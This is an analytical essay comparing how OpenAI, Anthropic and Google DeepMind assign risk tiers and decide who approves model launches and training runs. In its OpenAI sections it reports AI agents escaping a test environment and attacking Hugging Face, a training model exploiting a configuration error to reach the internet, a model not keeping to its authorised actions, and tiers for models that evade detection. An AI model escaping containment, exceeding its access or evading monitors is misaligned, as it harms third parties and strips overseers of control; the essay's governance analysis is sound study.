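A company that adds risk levels to match each launch more exactly to its risk also adds boundaries that people can dispute, and its measurements may be too rough to support them. Suppose test scores are spread evenly and can be wrong by four points either way. If each level covers 10 points, 80% of models score within four points of a boundary. If each covers 25 points, 32% do. One framework in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has only three levels, and each leads to a different action. The developer releases and monitors a low-risk system, restricts or withholds one with an identified risk, and does not deploy a high-risk one. If two levels have the same approver and the same safeguards, the company can merge them.

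Gaps in the triggers are harder to see. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, under which the company listed abilities that might need stronger safeguards but had no fixed threshold yet. Such a list is better than pretending to know the right threshold, but somebody still has to decide what happens when a model turns out to have one of the listed abilities. Risks can also add up. Ziosi and colleagues find that company frameworks mostly judge each risk separately and seldom explain how to combine them, while the European code also calls for developers to judge the overall risk. Calder's matrix handles combined risks poorly, because a model just below three different thresholds goes to level 2 unless a reviewer objects. The company could fix this by letting the scope panel send any model to level 3 if its overall risk looks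 serious or it fits none of the rows.

A product team can also stay below a trigger by splitting a release into small steps. If a gain of five points on a capability test counts as material, the team could release five updates that each gain four points, improving the model by 20 points without leaving level 1. The Frontier Model Forum describes the same effect across the industry as "risk creep", where many models each add too little risk to cross a threshold but together add a great deal.

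Calder can prevent this by comparing each update with the last version that had a full review. It should also count a series of small trials as one release. The Forum notes that a fixed baseline could handicap a developer whose rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. That is a serious objection to a fixed limit on what a company may release, but a much weaker one to a fixed trigger for review, which takes some senior people's time and need not stop the launch.

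Guarding against gaps and splitting tends to send more launches to the top. A board committee that considers 12 launches in a three-hour meeting can give each one 15 minutes. It will then mostly accept what management proposes, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest counting how many decisions change after a challenge. If none has changed in a year, the triggers may be too sensitive or the committee too passive, and someone will have to read the records to find out which. Any loosening of the triggers should wait for a scheduled revision, when no particular launch depends on it.

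### Tiers of capability and tiers of harm

Calder's levels depend mostly on what a model can do. Capability is only a proxy for harm, because harm also depends on who wants to misuse the model and what obstacles they face. Caputo and colleagues would prefer tiers based on expected harm, which combines the likelihood and severity of a harm, wherever someone can estimate both. Other industries already work this way. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation standard that failures preventing continued safe flight should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. For British nuclear plants, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

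Caputo and colleagues consider cyberattacks a promising place to start quantifying risk, because organisations already report many incidents and smaller harms will probably appear before the worst ones. Loss of human control over an AI system is much harder to quantify. For risks of that kind, they recommend tiers based on representative scenarios, or on capabilities where even scenarios are impossible. Their memo reports expert opinion and draws on industries that can often estimate failure rates from past failures. It does not compare launch decisions made under different kinds of tier. For now, capability thresholds with generous margins seem to me easier to justify than a precise probability for an event nobody has observed.

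Caputo and colleagues think developers should eventually weigh a model's benefits against its risks, but would leave benefits out of the tiers until someone can measure and compare the two. Benefits should also stay out of the choice of approver because, if they could lower a launch's risk level, the most profitable launches would get the least senior review. The approver can still consider benefits when deciding whether to launch.

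Researchers also favour assigning tiers repeatedly. Caputo and colleagues propose forecasting a model's tier before training, based on the planned computing power and data, then checking the forecast during training, after training and after release. METR's (2025) template for company frameworks similarly has developers specify when they will run lighter and fuller evaluations. An early forecast gives the company time to prepare safeguards and warn the likely approvers, who might otherwise first hear of the model after the launch date is set.

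After release, someone must start any reclassification, because there is no launch proposal to prompt a review. If a researcher finds a new jailbreak in August, a model approved in March may belong one risk level higher. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), the European code requires developers to assign and document responsibility for these risks at every level of the organisation. In Calder's case, that should include naming the person who must reopen the March decision.

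## Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the final decision on every launch that the company's Preparedness Framework covers. A riskier launch needs stronger safeguards, but the approver stays the same, unlike in Calder's matrix, where riskier launches go to more senior approvers. Appendix B, a single page in the version dated 15 April 2025, sets out the division of powers. When OpenAI published a second framework in May 2026, it described the older one as still "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

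### From test results to a decision

The framework covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an earlier report on safeguards already deals with the risk. OpenAI's examples include every frontier model it plans to release and any agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) that substantially extends what such systems can do, even if only staff use it. They also include significant changes, such as fine-tuning or a release of weights, and small updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. In doubtful cases, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from different parts of the company, decides whether the framework applies. The SAG also approves the threat models, which describe how an ability could lead to severe harm. It only advises on launches, but these powers give it a good deal of influence over which launches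 get a review and what the reviewers look for.

The company's staff then run automated tests and submit the results to the SAG in a Capabilities Report. The SAG can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies. If the model has crossed a threshold, the SAG also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, the evidence that they work, the remaining risk and any weaknesses in the evidence. The SAG can then recommend the launch, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose other conditions. OpenAI wants these requests to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

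Altman or his delegate appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms, which he can renew. He also appoints the chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. Even if five of six members opposed a launch, the SAG could recommend it if the chair was in favour, and Appendix B does not require the chair to report the split. If a chief executive found a member troublesome, he could let her term run out instead of dismissing her.

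The recommendation then goes to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning Altman or his delegate, who also accepts any residual risk. Appendix B doesn't limit whom Altman can choose as his delegate. He could choose the head of safety or the head of product, and they might treat the same launch differently.

The framework does limit what Altman may decide as chief executive. OpenAI must not deploy a model that has reached the High threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. He would break this rule if he called the safeguards inadequate and launched anyway, but he can reject the SAG's opinion and find them adequate. The rule therefore obliges him to defend a factual claim, which is a useful check if other people can examine that claim. OpenAI has committed to publishing its reasoning for major deployments. Employees may also ask for a summary of the test results and the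 SAG's recommendation, with exceptions for highly sensitive information, and could learn from it that Altman had overruled the group.

Altman can also decide without hearing from the SAG. Appendix B specifies that the group has no power to "filibuster", meaning to block a decision by drawing out its review. This default rule falls between "silence means wait" and "silence means go", because a launch still needs approval from Altman or his delegate, but he need not wait for the review. Unlike Calder's rules, the clause sets no deadline, and it does not require the SAG to be late before the chief executive can act. On its widest reading, he could approve a launch the day before the group was due to receive the report. Nothing in Appendix B would prevent this, though OpenAI may never have used the clause that way.

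If a severe risk develops quickly, OpenAI can ask the SAG to process a report urgently, and the SAG chair should work with the chief executive on an immediate response. Changes to the framework follow the ordinary process, in which the SAG reviews them and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive decides. He can therefore amend the rules that bind him, though the board can reverse his decisions. Appendix B does not mention the Deployment Safety Board, the joint body with Microsoft.

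### What the 2025 version changed

The first version, from December 2023, had four levels of risk: low, medium, high and critical. OpenAI dropped the lower two in April 2025 because they had played no practical part in its work. It also replaced the Preparedness Scorecard with the Capabilities Report and added the Safeguards Report as a second document for the SAG to review.

The second report corrected a mistake in how OpenAI judged safeguards. OpenAI had previously rerun the dangerous-capability tests on the protected model, an approach its 2025 change log describes as flawed. A model that refuses every test question gets a reassuringly low score, but the score is little evidence of what happens when a user gets past the refusals. Approvers now have to consider each safeguard and the evidence for it, which is harder but much more relevant to their decision.

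The revision also narrowed what the SAG reviews. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework's risk categories because it did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company now handles persuasion through its usage policies, its rules for model behaviour and investigations of misuse. The change log presents the governance section as a clarification, so by OpenAI's account the revision did not change who holds power.

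OpenAI's plans in 2023 also gave a prominent role to a Preparedness team. In a statement for that year's AI safety summit in the United Kingdom, the company described a dedicated team that would drive the framework and carry out the necessary research. Whether OpenAI has since disbanded the team is disputed, and the two frameworks do not settle the question. Appendix B gives the team no role by name, and has the SAG oversee the framework with the head of the safety organisation. In May 2026, OpenAI still listed a Head of Preparedness among the people who could propose changes to its second framework, but a company can keep such a post after moving the staff elsewhere.

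Disbanding the team could change how much the approver knows about a model, though it would not change who approves the launch. The SAG can hardly give better advice than the two reports allow. Who now runs the tests and writes those reports, and how much time they have, therefore matters more than whether a team keeps the old name.

### How far the board's safety committee can go

When OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Altman was one of the four directors on it, even though the committee was supposed to help the board oversee his decisions.

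Sam Altman left OpenAI's safety committee in September 2024. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel. OpenAI promised that management would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major model releases, and that the committee would then oversee launches "along with the full board". *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reports that the committee also gained the authority to delay launches until the company had addressed safety concerns.

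Those five words could mean that the SSC can delay a launch by itself, with the board holding the same power separately, or that the SSC needs the board's agreement. The April 2025 framework does not settle which reading is right, because it gives the SSC visibility into the company's processes but mentions no power to delay.

The committee's authority became more definite in October 2025, when agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to adopt a new corporate structure. Fortune (2025) carried an Associated Press interview with Kolter and described his four-person panel as able to halt the release of systems it finds unsafe. The Bangladeshi news agency UNB reports him as saying that the agreements confirm the committee's authority to delay or block a release until safety measures are in place. However, the same report quotes him as saying "we can request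 delays", which would suggest that the committee only advises. Kolter may have been speaking loosely, and most of the evidence favours a veto, but the distinction matters most when the committee and management disagree.

Kolter would not tell his interviewer whether the committee had ever used the power, so outsiders cannot even count its refusals.

The SSC's concerns are broader than the SAG's. Kolter told the Associated Press that they cover "the entire swath of safety and security issues", and the article's examples include a chatbot so badly designed that it harms people's mental health. An update like the sycophantic version of GPT-4o would therefore concern the SSC, even though it falls outside the SAG's three categories (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research). But OpenAI promised the SSC briefings only for major releases, and it did not treat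 that update as needing unusual scrutiny. The SSC could have stopped the launch only if someone had told it about the problem beforehand.

No published rule requires OpenAI to wait for a decision from its Safety and Security Committee before launching a model. The committee therefore has to object before the launch, and it depends on management to tell it when the launch is planned.

### Three risk tiers and an Irish board

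The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 adds legal duties to this arrangement and sets a much lower threshold for harm than the Preparedness Framework. Under it, OpenAI counts a risk as systemic if a model could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. An accident that killed 200 people would meet this definition but fall well short of severe harm under the Preparedness Framework.

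The three tiers for biological and chemical weapons follow the same pattern as those for cyberattacks. A model in the first tier offers little more help than a search engine, or only minor help to experts. A model in the second gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats. A model in the third can help an expert develop a dangerous new threat or, when connected to laboratory equipment, can complete the whole process without a human. For both kinds of risk, the second and third tiers repeat the High and Critical thresholds of the older framework almost word for word.

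OpenAI also has tiers for loss of control. A model in the second tier matches human experts on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests. A model in the third tier surpasses the best experts on most complex projects, and people monitoring it can no longer rule out that it is escaping their control. The company calls most of these tiers exploratory. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections. It thinks monitoring after launch may address that risk better than testing beforehand.

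The approver again stays the same at higher risk tiers. A model "may be deployed" if its residual risk is acceptable; otherwise, OpenAI does not deploy it without further safeguards. Under Appendix B, the chief executive or his delegate judges whether the risk is acceptable.

The new element is the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited. This subsidiary is the legal provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the European Union and is responsible for complying with the EU code of practice. Its directors "exercise systemic risk oversight" for EU purposes. OpenAI does not list their powers, so this could mean that they can refuse to offer a model in Europe, or only that they receive reports and ask questions. A company that carries the legal responsibility has a strong reason to want the power to refuse. But a parent company can normally replace a subsidiary's directors, and the Irish board seems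 unlikely to hold back a model that headquarters has decided to release worldwide.

Management also presents material changes to the framework to the Irish board and the SSC "for oversight", but OpenAI does not say that either body has to approve them. OpenAI's legal department runs the process, and management publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days.

### The decisions on Astra

OpenAI first applied these rules to a model at the Critical threshold in the summer of 2026. On 6 August, after several days of tests on its forthcoming model Astra, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical abilities in cyberattacks. It disclosed this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would expand its testing, pause internal activities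 that did not meet stricter security requirements, and slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

To its credit, OpenAI did not wait for proof. Its response is consistent with the Preparedness Framework, which also applies the safeguards for Critical models to models that OpenAI forecasts will reach the Critical threshold. Once a model has reached that threshold, the framework is stricter and requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

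On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold. Two days later it began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra, at first to a limited set of organisations, and said that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. OpenAI must therefore have judged by then that the condition for continuing was met. The April 2025 framework details controls for High but has no standard for Critical, so the company must have settled on one later, possibly during the few weeks it was preparing the release.

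OpenAI's management could end the halt, the strictest rule in the framework, by writing a document. Rules are supposed to be written in advance because a company with a finished model has a reason to specify a standard that its existing safeguards can meet. OpenAI's standard may still have been good, and engineers who knew what Astra could do were perhaps better placed to write it than people guessing in 2025.

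The public account does not show who made these decisions. In August, OpenAI wrote that test results and expert assessments "have led us to conclude" that it could not rule out the danger. "Us" could mean the SAG, Altman or a wider group of executives. If the company followed Appendix B, the SAG reviewed the evidence and made a recommendation, and Altman or his delegate approved the release and accepted the residual risk. Outsiders do not know what the SAG recommended, whether any member disagreed, or whether the SSC examined the launch beforehand. The restrictions on access could have come from the SAG's advice, a demand by the SSC or Altman's own caution, and each would imply something different about how much power the reviewers have.

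### The model that OpenAI held back

According to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported later in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back.

This is the clearest known case of OpenAI stopping a planned launch, and it is some evidence that the company's reviews can change its plans. OpenAI gave up a release that its competitors would have had to respond to. But the published accounts do not establish who stopped it. Altman may have done so on the SAG's advice. The SSC may have blocked the launch, which would be the first known use of its power to do so. Or the research staff may have withdrawn the model before anyone asked for approval, in which case there was no formal decision to report.

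The case cannot show whether anyone at OpenAI can stop a launch that the chief executive wants, because nothing public indicates that he and the holder of the veto disagreed. He had good reasons of his own for caution that month, after a summer of incidents involving the company's agents.

### Approval before there is a launch

The worst of those incidents occurred in July 2026, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. It did not involve a launch. On 18 August, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards for every stage of training and acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training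 in which a model improves by trial and reward.

The Preparedness Framework already covers some internal use of models. A model at the High threshold for cyberattacks needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before staff use it at large scale, and the SAG can review powerful agents that are used only inside the company. But Appendix B focuses on deployments and does not say who may start a training run or restart one after an accident.

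That gap soon had practical consequences. In September, a model in training exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI halted the training of its most capable models. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this was the second such pause in three months and that training restarted on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. It does not name the person who judged that training could safely resume.

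OpenAI has begun to build an approval process for this stage. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argued that structured safety documentation "should be required" before the company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, an aspiration. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI had made an approved safety case compulsory for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. A central system called Control Room blocks jobs from continuing without authorisation, and jobs are also blocked if Control Room itself breaks down. OpenAI has therefore adopted a "silence means wait" rule for software, which it declined to do for the SAG.

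Raj's report does not name the approver of these safety cases. If the research team's own manager approves them, the requirement mainly ensures that someone writes the argument down. Approval by someone outside the team with the power to refuse would be close to the authority that nobody below the chief executive has over launches.

On 18 November, OpenAI described how its safeguards change from research to internal use to public release. In research, the company relies mostly on isolating a model from other systems. When staff begin to use the model, it may reach the wider internet, internal messages and the company's code, so OpenAI relies more on behavioural tests and close monitoring. Public release adds safeguards against misuse. The determinations from the safety reviews between stages "may be reviewed" with the SAG, under the oversight of the SSC. That wording allows a model to move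 from research into daily use by thousands of employees without the SAG seeing it. This would be sensible for a minor model but not for another Astra, and a fixed trigger for SAG review would remove the uncertainty.

Two days earlier, California had sued OpenAI over the July attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company failed to follow its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. If that is true, either the people running the tests had authority to continue or nobody could stop them. No court has tested the allegations. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a company spokesman objected that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every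 major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published since the attack.

### The unfinished rewrite

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical threshold. It announced a rewrite in August 2026. On 19 August, eWeek reported that a new version was in preparation, less than two weeks before OpenAI placed Astra at that threshold. In late September, OpenAI was still working on a separate framework to codify its safety practices for training.

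OpenAI does not seem to have published a new Preparedness Framework by mid-November. On 10 November, the most recent entries on its *Safety* page were about Control Room, GPT-6 Cyber (a cybersecurity model) and the prevention of violence. OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year, and it may have done so without publishing a revision. But the expectation about Critical models was more specific, and OpenAI appears not to have met it. It launched its most dangerous model to date under rules that it had written for less capable models and had already decided to replace.

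## Who decides at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and other developers

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decide together whether a model's risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind gives the decision to a body that it doesn't name, and Microsoft, Meta and Amazon give it to senior executives. None of these companies' frameworks, nor OpenAI's, requires board approval for an ordinary launch. Anthropic does require it in one case, when its argument for going ahead depends heavily on what its rivals are doing.

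### Two signatures at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, ties most approvals to Risk Reports that the company publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all models in public use and any internal models that could pose significantly greater risks than those already reported. Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft the report, other staff look for weaknesses in it, and the company usually asks some outsiders for comments. The report then goes to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans for development or deployment that follow from it. After approving the report, they send it, their decision and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate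 body.

The RSO is a staff member who carries out the policy. The job includes approving development and deployment decisions based on the risk assessments, checking major contracts against the policy, and making sure the work has enough resources. Since a decision needs the signatures of both the RSO and the chief executive, the RSO should be able to stop a launch by refusing to sign, which OpenAI's advisory group can't do. But Anthropic doesn't specify whether that refusal is final or whether the chief executive can treat it as advice. The policy also doesn't specify who appoints the RSO or who can remove them.

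Anthropic designed the Trust in 2023 as an independent group of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. It planned for the Trust to elect a majority of the board within four years, so the trustees influence the company mainly by choosing directors. Their powers over particular risks are newer and weaker. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of policy changes that on 29 April the Trust gained regular briefings, the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and the right to approve the reviewers. Requesting a review does not stop a launch, though a critical review might embarrass the company into changing its plans.

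An outside review also ordinarily comes after Amodei and the RSO have made their decision. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks them for public comments within 30 days. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing the review before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may later require this.

A bigger difficulty is that Anthropic can launch models between Risk Reports. Suppose it publishes a Risk Report on 1 September, describing its models as they stood on 2 August, and releases a new model on 3 August. The next report may not appear until 1 March, almost seven months after the release. If the new model is significantly more capable than any the company has publicly analysed, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of its risks. The RSO must still approve the launch. But the rule that sends decisions to the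 board and the Trust applies to Risk Reports, and Anthropic has no similar rule for these separate analyses. The trustees might hear about the launch at a briefing, and the directors would probably hear about it somehow, but the policy doesn't guarantee that either group will be told.

If Anthropic determines that a model used only by its staff poses significantly greater risks than earlier models, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Its next Risk Report must also cover how the company decided to deploy the model and whether that decision still seems reasonable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section on a review process before internal deployment, so the company has some check at that stage.

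At Anthropic, plans that rest on a report must wait until both Amodei and the RSO have approved it. The company can go ahead without a response from the directors and trustees, because it does not ordinarily ask them for a decision.

The board has more power over the policy itself. Amodei and the RSO propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, whereas OpenAI's chief executive can change his company's Preparedness Framework unless the board steps in. Anthropic's chief executive therefore can't change the rules on his own just before a launch. The approval requirement did not stop the company from removing its best-known rule, because the board can approve such changes.

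### What replaced the promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could proceed if a model was far enough below the capability thresholds, or if it had crossed one and the required safeguards were in place. If Anthropic could not introduce those safeguards at once, it could use other measures in the meantime, as long as they reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

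Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February, makes the company's decisions depend partly on what other developers do. It separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the industry-wide measures alone. Anthropic reasons that the danger to society comes from all developers together. It argues that if one careful company stops, careless ones will set the pace, and the careful one will no longer be able to do safety research on the most capable models.

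An invented example shows the argument's strength and its flaw. Suppose that the models of Anthropic's rivals create a 5% chance of a catastrophe, and that Anthropic's model raises this to only 5.2% because most people who would misuse it could use a rival's instead. Anthropic might well consider the absolute risk of 5.2% far too high. But the marginal risk, the part its model adds, is only 0.2 percentage points, so a pause would achieve little and could even make matters worse. Every rival can make the same calculation and find that its own contribution is small too. If they all carry on for that reason, nobody deals with the 5% risk.

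Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model, roughly one that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will build one soon. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that it has contained that risk. Anthropic will then delay until it matches their protections. If only one competitor introduces a better safeguard, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

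These conditions will seldom hold in a close race. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, a business newspaper report by Mathur, quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. With a gap that short, Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that nobody would catch up soon. The second situation requires all serious competitors to be careful, so a single careless one releases Anthropic from the promise.

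The rewrite also changed what Amodei and the RSO have to decide. Under the old rule, they had to decide whether the required safeguards were in place. Now a Risk Report has to explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and why. This is a more honest description of a decision that companies were probably making anyway, but it leaves much more to their judgement.

Anthropic compensates for this by bringing in other approvers. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report first. Silence does not count as approval, and either body can refuse. The old policy would have stopped Anthropic in many of these cases, whereas the new one lets it go ahead if both bodies approve. Requiring approval from two bodies outside management is a real constraint, and OpenAI's framework has no equivalent.

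The strength of the special procedure depends on who decides whether the comparison with rivals played a major role. Anthropic has the RSO interpret the policy, so one of the two people whose decision would go to the board also has a large say in whether it goes there. A Risk Report could contain ten pages on a model's medical value and one paragraph on rivals, and its approvers could sincerely regard the comparison as minor. They could also accept a high risk for the benefits alone, without mentioning rivals, and the special procedure would not apply. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the trigger as a decision "partly based" on marginal risk, which would include more cases. In the July text, partial reliance on marginal risk only obliges Anthropic to publish extra analysis, such as a comparison of its safeguards with its competitors'.

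GovAI sees an advantage in the new reports because they let Anthropic declare the risk from the whole industry unacceptable even while it proceeds. Such a declaration would be awkward for the company and useful to governments, but it would not make the launch safer.

### The threshold that Anthropic met in November

Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress is accelerating dramatically, probably because research is being automated.

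The second threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect a doubling of the rate of progress, and that automation plausibly account for much of the increase. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, so the effective scale of AI training grows by a factor of 9. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which gives a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. The threshold isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI is doing a great deal of the research.

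Anthropic based its determination on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain in the model's system card (the technical report that accompanies a model). Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the determination is about the company's progress and the system card is about a single model.

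Whether Anthropic or one of its models has met the threshold affects who checks the company's work. Anthropic must commission at least one outside review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need. A model counts as highly capable if the model itself crosses the threshold. If Anthropic has met the threshold but none of its models has, the company could argue that the review is not yet compulsory, and the RSO would interpret the rule. The condition on omitted information is better designed because management cannot block a finding by disagreeing with it. The chief executive, the RSO, the board or the Trust can each declare that the public report leaves out too much.

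Amodei and the RSO still decide whether to launch a model that meets the threshold, unless they rely heavily on marginal risk. Anthropic also recommends that every developer at this level restrict what its own people can do with its models, "up to and including the company's CEO", but it hasn't promised to do so itself if other developers don't.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January, Mathur reports. The delay of at least six weeks was meant to strengthen the company's security and its work on alignment, which means getting models to act on the values their developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve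 safety*, instead reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. The company could have done both, but the two decisions would need different approvals and have different consequences, because a delay in training affects a model that doesn't exist yet, while a pause in releases holds back a finished one that customers may be waiting for.

Anthropic therefore slowed down nine months after it gave up its promise to do so. Its policy allows this, and in April the company had clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it should. The delay suggests that dropping the promise did not mean the company would never stop. But Anthropic can end a voluntary delay whenever it chooses, and it isn't clear whether the RSO, the board or the Trust had any part in the decision. Amodei seems to want more than voluntary restraint, because he also called for a law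 that would let regulators block releases and even internal training.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

The best-known launch decision under the new policy came in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access only to a limited group of organisations for defensive work, so that they could find and repair weaknesses before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic explained in the model's system card that these abilities were the main reason for the restriction, and that the Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it.

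The policy's text supports this. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. The version that METR compared in December 2025 also covered cyber operations, but the rewritten policy's table of thresholds does not include them. OpenAI's framework would have required safeguards for a model with such abilities, because cyberattacks are one of its three categories. At Anthropic, whoever decided to restrict Mythos Preview did so at their own discretion.

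This is to the company's credit, but Anthropic had no threshold for the abilities that worried it most that spring. A different chief executive could have released the model to everyone without breaking any rule on cyberattacks. Careful people made up for the incomplete policy, but written rules are supposed to help when the people in charge are less careful or in more of a hurry.

Anthropic has explained why it imposed the restriction more fully than how it made the decision. Under version 3.1, which had taken effect on 2 April, the decision presumably belonged to Amodei and the RSO, and the policy required no vote by the board or the Trust. Outsiders cannot tell whether the two agreed from the start, whether one persuaded the other, or whether the directors were consulted anyway. The case would be strong evidence that the second signature matters if the RSO had insisted on the restriction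 against Amodei's wishes, but not if Amodei wanted it himself.

Amodei has since cited the delay of Mythos in Anthropic's defence. In the autumn, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin published reasons to doubt the company's commitment to safety, including that the rewritten policy "abandons unilateral commitments" to slow down or stop. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Amodei answered with a list that included the delay, the company's support for California's AI safety law and its strict filtering of biological questions. Amodei conceded that one could suggest an ulterior motive for every item. Zvi accepts that Anthropic gave up a good deal by taking these actions, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations left it little choice. He doesn't say which of these explanations fits Mythos, and a single decision by a company under many pressures probably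 can't show which is right.

After a restricted release, Anthropic also has to decide when to let more people in. The RSO reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, and the general power to approve deployments should cover a wider release. But Anthropic has no fixed rule that adding a new group of users requires a fresh approval, so it could widen access in small steps without one.

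### Google DeepMind's unnamed approver

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) is clearer about when a launch needs approval than about who gives it. The launch must wait for approval from the "appropriate governance function", which the framework doesn't identify, and Google sets no deadline after which it could proceed without that approval. This rule is sound, and it is stricter than OpenAI's because Google doesn't provide for anyone to act before the review is complete.

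Google DeepMind's description of who approves a release has become vaguer. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that the "appropriate corporate governance body" would review the safety case, and that general release would follow only if that body approved. A body suggests several people deciding together, but the current text refers to a function, which could be one manager. The change may only be a matter of drafting, but an outsider cannot rule out that a single executive gives the approval.

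In an update on its responsible AI work, Google (2026) is more specific, naming "Google DeepMind’s Launch Review forum, which approves model releases". Google reviews applications built on the models separately. The forum may well be the governance function of the framework, but Google doesn't connect the two. The forum's name also doesn't indicate who sits on it, whether its members vote, or whether the head of the laboratory can overrule them.

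Google's governance section mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with "escalation procedures" but doesn't describe them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes the new lower capability levels and the tougher security standard, but calls the governance section thin and objects that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement. The criticism seems right, because an escalation procedure could send the hardest cases to the board of Google's parent company or to the next manager up, which would offer very different protection.

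The framework's exceptions show how much discretion the unnamed approver has. Google may skip the full assessment of a model's dangerous abilities before a low-risk external release, for example to a small number of trusted testers. The governance function must first find that the residual risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached one of the levels. This exception is reasonable because a company needs a way to let outside experts examine a model, but it lets the same function judge the evidence and decide when some of it isn't needed.

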